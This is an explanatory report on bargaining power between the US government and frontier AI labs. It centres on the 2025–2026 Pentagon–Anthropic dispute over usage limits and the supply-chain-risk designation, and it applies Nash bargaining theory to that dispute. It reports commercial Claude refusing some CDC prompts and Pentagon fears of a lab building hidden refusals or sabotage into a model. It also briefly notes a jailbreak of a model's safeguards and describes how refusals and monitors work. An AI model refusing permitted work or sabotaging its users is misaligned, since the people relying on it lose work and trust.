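# Bargaining power between the US government and frontier AI labs

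## What is a bilateral monopoly, and what does the government buy from AI labs?

The US government buys advanced AI from a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. People in the field call them frontier labs because they train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Their most contentious customer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its most difficult dispute with a lab has been over which tasks the military may give a model and who decides, rather than over price.

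The relationship between the US government and frontier AI labs suits tools that economists built for markets with so few buyers or sellers that there is no going rate. In these markets, the terms depend on bargaining power, which is each side's ability to get the terms it wants.

### One buyer, one seller

A monopoly is a market with one seller, and a monopsony is a market with one buyer. A monopsony buyer can push terms below the competitive level because sellers have no one else to sell to. An oligopoly has a few sellers, each large enough that its choices affect the others. In a bilateral monopoly, one buyer faces one seller, and the terms depend on bargaining.

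If a valley has many homeowners but only one builder to repair their houses, the builder has a monopoly. Three builders would make an oligopoly. If one landlord owns every house and a dozen builders want the work, the landlord has a monopsony and can make a low take-it-or-leave-it offer. With one landlord and one builder, there is a bilateral monopoly, and neither can point to a rival's offer. They will probably reach a deal because the roof needs mending and the builder needs the money, but the market doesn't determine the terms.

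Harrison (2019) draws this as a range in *The Cold War*, a lecture on the economics of defense markets. The range runs from the monopsony price, which a buyer able to dictate the price would pay, up to the monopoly price, which a seller able to dictate it would charge. Harrison calls the gap between them the "contract zone", and bargaining power determines where in that zone the deal falls. The idea also applies to terms other than price, since a clause on what the buyer may do with the product can be closer to what one side or the other wants.

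Britain's nuclear submarine program is one of the clearest defense examples of a bilateral monopoly. *Defence acquisition and procurement* (Smith, 2022) describes three sites that serve it: a BAE shipyard that builds the boats, a Rolls-Royce plant that makes the reactor cores, and a state-owned site where a contractor assembles the warheads. Each contractor is a monopoly supplier, and the Ministry of Defence is the only customer. That position did not ensure that the ministry got what it wanted on time. Projects to build new facilities at the three sites ran between 1.7 and 6.3 years late and £1.35 billion over budget in total. But the ministry could take a supplier into public ownership, and in November 2020 it announced that it would do this with the warhead contractor, which had been publicly owned before. Whether frontier AI resembles this case is debatable, because several labs compete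 and all of them have customers other than the government.

### A buyer that also makes the rules

Smith points out that governments buying weapons are often much more than customers. They may pay for the research, decide which countries the firm can export to, help market the product abroad, or own the firm outright.

Some of this applies to AI. The Pentagon pays labs to build prototypes, and it controls permissions that labs need before they can sell for sensitive work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before a Pentagon agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

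Unlike an ordinary buyer, the government also writes the law under which both sides bargain. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritize, and in some cases compel, private production for national defense. Another law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems as a "supply chain risk". According to the district court, Congress passed that law out of concern in 2010 that the globalization of the information technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems and networks open to attack.

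This double role affects even the wording of contracts. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has required an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, which allows every use the law permits. The clause restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does, and the Pentagon is part of the government that makes and interprets that law. OpenAI accepted wording of this kind, but argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, and that later changes to those rules would therefore not loosen the terms.

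The government, though, does not bargain as a single actor. Smith calls the groups inside a defense department "warring tribes". In the United States, Congress and the courts are also separate actors, and in August 2026 the California court ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

### What the labs sell

A large language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to a prompt. Running the model requires the weights and enough suitable chips, so anyone who lacks either needs access through someone who has both. Some developers let anyone download their weights, but the leading American labs mostly keep theirs private and sell access.

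The simplest form of access is a cloud service. The customer sends a prompt to a model running on servers operated by the lab or its cloud partner, and receives an answer. The lab can therefore filter what passes through or cut off an account. OpenAI says its deployment on the Pentagon's classified networks is "cloud-only" and uses safety software that OpenAI runs. It also says it does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone.

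AI labs can also sell to the government through a prime contractor, a company that holds the main government contract and brings in its own suppliers. Anthropic's model, Claude, entered classified work this way in November 2024. The data company Palantir built Claude into its AI platform and ran it in a secure environment with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), as the companies announced in Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*.

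Here the lab has far less control. The district court took it as undisputed that Anthropic only hands the model over, to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and afterwards cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The evidence for this came from Anthropic, but the government offered nothing to rebut it and backed away from Pentagon officials' earlier warnings of hidden backdoors. Anthropic also cannot patch the delivered copy as a software firm patches a program, and has to train a new model to replace it. A lab that sells this way still decides whether to supply the next copy.

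Labs also make special versions of their models for government. The Pentagon has used one, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic says these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at languages and dialects that matter to intelligence work. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*, OpenAI and xAI have equivalents called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Agencies want these versions because commercial models may refuse their prompts. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

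### Refusals, monitors and contract terms

A lab can limit what a customer does with a model in several ways, which differ in who can enforce the limits once the customer has the model. Public arguments about "guardrails" tend to conflate them.

A trained refusal is a tendency to decline certain requests that the lab builds into the model's weights during training, so every copy of the weights has it. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept, a news outlet, asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. Refusals need no supervision, but they are imprecise because a model often cannot tell whether a request comes from an epidemiologist or a poisoner.

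A monitoring safeguard is separate software that scans prompts and answers. On the commercial version of Claude, it can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

A usage restriction is a contract term that bars certain uses. The terms for Claude Gov allowed many uses that Anthropic's commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon does, so it would have to learn of a breach from someone else.

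OpenAI emphasized this difference when it announced its classified agreement in February 2026. It claimed that other labs had reduced their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas OpenAI would keep full control of its safety software, update its classifiers (the programs that flag forbidden uses) and involve its own security-cleared staff. If the deployment works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI can see and stop more than a lab that relies mainly on usage policies. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that it ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

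Negotiations now also cover how often a model refuses requests. The same investigation found a contract document describing "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement does not contain it.

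### How a model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level", according to how sensitive the data on them is. At AWS, for example, ordinary US data centers are approved for level 2, a separate government cloud for levels 4 and 5, and an isolated Secret Region for level 6, which covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

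The first gate is the environment where the model will run. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates and authorizes cloud services for the Pentagon, as Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* explains. DISA's public security guide covers data only up to the Secret level, and its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies. A lab without its own accredited environment can use a partner's, as Anthropic did with Palantir's.

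The next step is testing the model. For Claude, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and then evaluate how the model behaves. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with what people produce. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation, though it answers questions and responds to feedback. The model gets approval for operational use only after these steps, and each new model goes through them again. This can be slow even for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT needed months of security testing before the Pentagon cleared it in August 2026.

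Accounts of which lab was first on classified networks are hard to reconcile, perhaps because a model can be approved for classified work before it is used there. *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that the Pentagon had approved Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models for the highest classification level by the first half of 2025. Yet Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to deploy on classified networks. Scientific American also says Anthropic was first, based on public accounts, and reported in early 2026 that tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI were not yet running on those networks.

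### The suppliers and the July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than answering one question. Each award was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* describes as a flexible instrument outside standard federal procurement rules.

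The figure is a ceiling, so the labs may receive much less. Even all four ceilings together are small by military standards. They equal 0.4% of US military procurement in 2018, which Harrison puts at $200 billion, including research and testing.

Under these agreements, the Pentagon and the labs also share information and advice. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The labs can receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and forecast the risks of their own coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer,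 told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The arrangement is also awkward for the Pentagon as a buyer, because it relies partly on the labs to learn what it is buying.

Later amendments extended the work to classified networks, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over those terms. By May 2026 the War Department had announced classified-network agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Only some of the eight are rival frontier labs. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle are there largely as cloud providers, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Some of the companies were still finalizing contracts when the Pentagon announced the agreements.

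Unclassified work runs mostly through a separate portal, GenAI.mil, which 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used within five months of its launch. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. He called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever lab had made it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon now has several suppliers, and it has legal powers that no private customer has. The labs have a product that the military wants, and each still decides what to train and what to offer. Can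 either side make the other accept terms it dislikes?

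## What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic?

The dispute began when the Pentagon tried to change an agreement that was already working. In the fall of 2025 it was using Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and had given no sign that it considered them a security problem. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those terms were in force. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had also made an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

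The fullest account of what followed is the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which is based on emails and sworn statements from both sides. The court ruled for Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington later ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case. The order is therefore more reliable on the events, most of which neither side disputes, than on the motives behind them.

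### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute arose during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

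That concession seemed to leave only a small gap between the two sides. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the Pentagon still wanted to make that decision itself, and Anthropic did not want to rely on a statement of intent.

From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Michael argued by email and traded draft contract language. Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that Amodei held to the same two limits throughout. His case was mostly about what Claude could do. Anthropic thought Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, it feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

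Amodei also made a legal argument about the clause itself. Anthropic held that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans, which lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the current rules. If so, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against the surveillance that worried the company. Better test results would not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

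On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This turned Michael's demand of one supplier into department policy, which presumably left him less room to make an exception.

Michael wrote on January 14 to restart the talks, according to Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*. The talks had lost several weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill in December. Amodei answered the next day with a long explanation of the limits he proposed. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Michael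 asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

Amodei also repeatedly offered Anthropic's help in moving the Pentagon's work off Claude if the department decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor. Anthropic's stated alternative to a deal was therefore to lose the customer, and it did not threaten to cut the military off.

Both sides were also talking in public. In January, Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", a reference to the talks with Anthropic. In their emails, both men complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to remarks by senior administration officials. The Pentagon later counted Anthropic's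 part in the publicity as a reason to distrust the company.

### An ultimatum with two threats

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. In a sworn statement that the government has not disputed, Heck said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

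He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

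The two threats were hard to justify together. A designation would mean that Claude was too risky to keep using, while an order under the 1950 law would mean that the government could not do without it. The California court later held this inconsistency against the government. As a bargaining tactic, though, the combination makes sense. Anthropic had already said that it could live with losing the contract, so threatening to cancel it gave the government little leverage. Both of Hegseth's alternatives were worse for the company than just losing the contract.

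In a public statement on February 26, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". But he wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that some uses were beyond what current models could do safely and reliably.

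President Trump responded first. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, he posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Agencies that relied on Claude, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He warned that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that period.

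A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. As written, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to draft its marketing. He also said that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months and that the decision was final.

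Civilian agencies that had no part in the argument over weapons dropped Claude within days. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator ended all use of it. State Department officials were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile sent the company stop-work orders.

### The designation, and an email that called the sides "very close"

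The formal paperwork followed the announcement. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk on March 2, and Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes on March 3. One was section 3252 of Title 10, the law from the 2010s that lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The other was section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

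The letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower than Hegseth's post. It cited section 3252 and legally barred the company from serving as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases involving national security systems. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and told it to write the ban into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also canceled its own contracts with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case. In that case, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

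But the negotiation continued. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei to say he had gone through Amodei's latest draft with the department's lawyers and thought "we are very close here". He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time".

The government argues this email shows it was not punishing Anthropic for speaking out, because it kept negotiating after the company's public statements. The district court found the email difficult to reconcile with a memo, written two days earlier, that called the company hostile and the risk unacceptable. The court thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal once it had punished Anthropic in public. The LessWrong commentary *anthropic vs dow 6 the court rules*, which is openly critical of Michael, concludes that only technical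 wording on domestic surveillance was left to settle. If so, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic when it was almost ready to accept the company's terms.

The emails end on March 4. That same day, according to the government's index of its evidence, the news site The Information published an internal memo that Amodei had sent to staff on February 27, just after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" and wrote that Anthropic was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump. The government later cited the memo as evidence of hostility, though the designation came before the memo was published. The leak almost certainly didn't help the talks, but whether it ended them is uncertain. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9.

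### What the Pentagon held against Anthropic

In his memorandum, Michael described a risk that had grown in stages, from a "potentially manageable" business negotiation to an "unacceptable national security threat".

In the first stage, Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth put this more strongly on X, accusing the company of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the president and the officials under him are responsible for how the country fights, and a supplier's terms of service should not limit their decisions. Anthropic replied that it claimed no such power. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years, had praised Claude, and could always switch to another supplier.

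Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained in a sworn statement that he meant a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from its usage policies, and treated the remark as an offer to relax those policies. Both descriptions may be fair. Allowing exceptions is a concession compared with a flat ban, but an officer with minutes to act would probably see having to phone a company for permission as much like a veto.

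Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the existing contract clearly allowed that use. He was referring to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor that supports Pentagon operations. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or that the operation was legal or moral. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and the government accepts that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection. A commander might still worry that a supplier who asks questions during one operation will refuse to support the next, though the evidence shows only one remark, which Amodei later disowned.

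Michael also accused Anthropic of "leveraging" good-faith negotiations for its own public relations and of becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic answered that it had long campaigned on AI safety and had a constitutional right to do so. Government lawyers responded that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused quietly. The California court did not believe this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the appeals judges in Washington traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal. Amodei refused publicly, and only a day before the directives, so the timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the publicity led to the designation.

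The last grievance was about sabotage. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, and in court the government argued instead that the company might quietly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. Lawfare, a legal publication, summarizes this as a fear of "undisclosed guardrails" that could endanger troops and civilians. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those came from the commercial version, and the court found no sign that the agency thought them malicious.

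This argument is more serious than the one about a remote off switch, because Anthropic trains refusals into its models and a customer cannot find them by inspecting the weights. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left the question of whether the Pentagon trusted Anthropic.

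A lack of trust in Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's ultimatum. The government told the court that the risk of hidden changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which the court took as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have protected Anthropic. If Hegseth's offer was genuine, the Pentagon was prepared to trust Anthropic if it signed. If the offer was not genuine, signing would not have averted the threat, so Anthropic lost little by refusing.

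### Doing business with a blacklisted company

The California court suspended the presidential directive, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26, but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. Government lawyers had meanwhile retreated from the ban on "any commercial activity". They told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to *ICYMI* by the law firm Wiley. On April 8 the Washington court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, so that exclusion remained. Anthropic said it was confident of eventually winning and was focused on "working productively with the government", the Maryland radio station WFMD reported.

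By then Anthropic had a new model that the government wanted. On April 7 it announced Mythos, which it was making available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access, and it later extended access to government partners. Anthropic also committed resources to securing critical software at no charge to its national security customers. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic described in its court filing as "productive and constructive".

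News reports from around that time indicated that the White House budget office was setting up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so it was reportedly adopting one Anthropic model while the rest of the department was supposed to be removing the others.

The next clash was over export controls, not weapons or surveillance. In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organizations and a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. On June 12 the administration imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick, writing on the blog Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) triggered the controls and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

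*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports a harsher version that Michael gave later. According to Michael, Anthropic refused to pull back the model after the government discovered the jailbreak, and was under export controls within two hours. The controls were a different sort of pressure from the designation, because they hit a product that Anthropic sold to the general public and the government did not have to be a customer to apply them.

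The episode ended within three weeks. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer considered it a national security threat (Constantin, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, June 19, 2026). He also signaled that he might ease the restrictions on the two models. Anthropic and the administration resolved the dispute over those restrictions on June 30, the same day the emails between Amodei and Michael became public in a court filing.

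### The Pentagon's position after the summer

The Pentagon did not change its position after Trump changed his tone, or after the California court's final ruling for Anthropic on August 27. In early September, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made public remarks about Anthropic, Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk for the department and the defense industry (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). At a conference on September 10, he explained, correctly, that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws and that the Washington court, which was handling what he called the more important case, had not suspended the second designation. He also complained that Anthropic had shopped for a friendly judge in California.

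The Pentagon was nearly finished with Claude anyway. Michael told reporters that work on Maven, a targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs for the military, had moved to other models "months ago", and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. That was about a month beyond the original 180 days, although the March injunction had interrupted the order. He called the change "great" and, Vincent reports, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael had an obvious interest in saying so, and he offered no measurements.

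On September 25 the Washington appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. One of the three judges dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

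Winning that case might not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Michael said in an interview published on October 19 that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said yes, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He had also become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, with responsibility for the government's relationship with the labs and for how they report incidents, so Anthropic would now have to deal with him on more than defense contracts.

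By early December 2026 neither side had announced a settlement or a new Pentagon contract, and the section 4713 designation was still in force.

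## How does bargaining theory say the two sides will divide the gains?

Hegseth's ultimatum changed what Anthropic would be left with if it refused, but not how useful Claude was to the Pentagon or how much it cost Anthropic to supply. In some economic models of bargaining, a threat like this changes the terms of a deal even if nobody carries it out, while in others the same threat makes no difference.

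### Why the market does not set a price

Suppose one government agency wants to buy a model from one lab. The numbers here are invented and could be in millions of dollars. The model is worth 100 to the agency and costs the lab 20 to supply, so a deal creates a total gain, S, of 80. If they reach no deal, the agency uses weaker software worth 30 to it after costs, and the lab earns a profit of 10 by using the same chips and staff for other customers. These amounts are the two sides' disagreement payoffs, written d_b for the buyer and d_s for the seller.

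The lab will not accept less than 30, which covers its costs and the 10 it could earn elsewhere. The agency will not pay more than 70, because above that price it would do better with the weaker software. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and changing the price within that range only shifts money between them.

In a market with many similar labs, one that asked for 60 would lose the sale to a rival asking for 55, and the labs would keep undercutting each other until the price was close to their costs. With one buyer and one seller, there is no rival to undercut the seller. In their survey of the field, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall that economists for years attributed the outcome to a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought it depended on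 psychological traits that their theory left out.

### Splitting the difference

The mathematician John Nash gave the problem a definite answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining, each of whom knows exactly what the other wants. He then set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

- No other available deal would make both sides better off.
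- If the two sides' positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

The answer must also not depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions. The two sides should pick the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, where each side's gain is its payoff from the deal minus its disagreement payoff.

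When the two sides can pay each other in money, the rule becomes simple. A deal in the example creates 80, and the two sides would have had 40 between them anyway, so they have 40 to divide. If the lab takes 10 of it and the agency 30, the product is 300. If each takes 20, the product is 400, and no other division gives more. Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left:

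Lab's payoff = d_s + ½(S − d_b − d_s)

The lab therefore gains 10 + 20 = 30. Supplying the model costs it 20, so the price is 50. The agency pays 50 for a model worth 100 to it, so it gains 50.

Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives an intuition for an equal split: the side getting the larger share has more to lose if talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, insists that Nash's rule only predicts what self-interested bargainers would do under ideal conditions and has no merit as an ethical concept. People have often read the rule as a standard of fairness, though Nash did not offer it as one.

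### What a threat does to the price

Now the agency threatens to designate the lab a security risk if it refuses to sell on the agency's terms. Other customers would then leave, and the lab would lose 30 instead of making a profit of 10. By Nash's formula, the lab's payoff falls to −30 + ½(80 − 30 + 30) = 10. The price falls from 50 to 30, so the agency saves 20 without carrying out the threat.

A designation might also hurt the agency, perhaps because its contractors rely on the lab's software. If carrying out the threat would cut the agency's disagreement payoff from 30 to 10, the price falls only to 40.

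| Situation | d_b | d_s | Price | Agency keeps | Lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 30 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Threat that would hurt only the lab | 30 | −30 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Threat that would hurt both | 10 | −30 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The price in each row is the midpoint between the lab's cost and the model's value, which is 60, plus half of (d_s − d_b). A threat therefore helps the agency only if it would hurt the lab more than the agency. A threat that would cost each side 40 would leave the price at 50.

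Nash's 1950 paper does not strictly cover threats like this, because it assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A private customer who walks away more or less fits that assumption, but a government that can blacklist a supplier does not. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats matter. Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey that each side in this version first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and those two threats determine the disagreement payoffs. The result holds only if the threats are binding, which is a strong assumption.

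### When walking away does not matter

"If they reach no deal" can mean that the talks drag on without a result or that one side leaves for good. In Binmore's example of a strike, each side's impasse payoff is what it gets during the strike, while the workers live on savings or strike pay and the firm loses production. Its exit payoff is what it gets if they part permanently, when the workers find other jobs and the firm hires other people. Labor economists have traditionally put the exit payoffs into Nash's formula. Binmore sees little justification for this unless the two sides can commit themselves to leaving.

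Binmore's reasoning comes from Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling, in which the two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that this kind of haggling leads to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided the right disagreement point is used. If the parties are pushed to settle by delay, the right point is the impasse.

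An outside option, the best alternative a party can take up by leaving, then matters only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. Economists call this the outside-option principle. In the example, suppose neither side gets anything while the talks continue and both are equally patient. They split the 80 equally, so each gets 40 and the price is 60. Both would do worse by leaving, since the agency would get 30 and the lab 10, so neither outside option "binds". Threatening to cut the lab's outside option from 10 to −30 changes nothing, because the lab was not going to use it.

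Suppose instead that a rival's model improves until the agency's outside option is worth 50. The lab now has to leave the agency with at least 50 to keep its business, so the price falls to 50. Under Nash's formula with exit payoffs, the same improvement would have cut the price from 50 to 40.

A designation can still lower the price if it hurts the lab before the two sides reach a deal. If customers start leaving as soon as the agency announces the designation, and this costs the lab 40 during the talks, the price drops from 60 to 40. Impatience also lowers the price the lab gets. If the lab discounts future money at twice the agency's rate, perhaps because it is short of cash, it gets a third of the gain instead of half, and the price is about 47 instead of 60.

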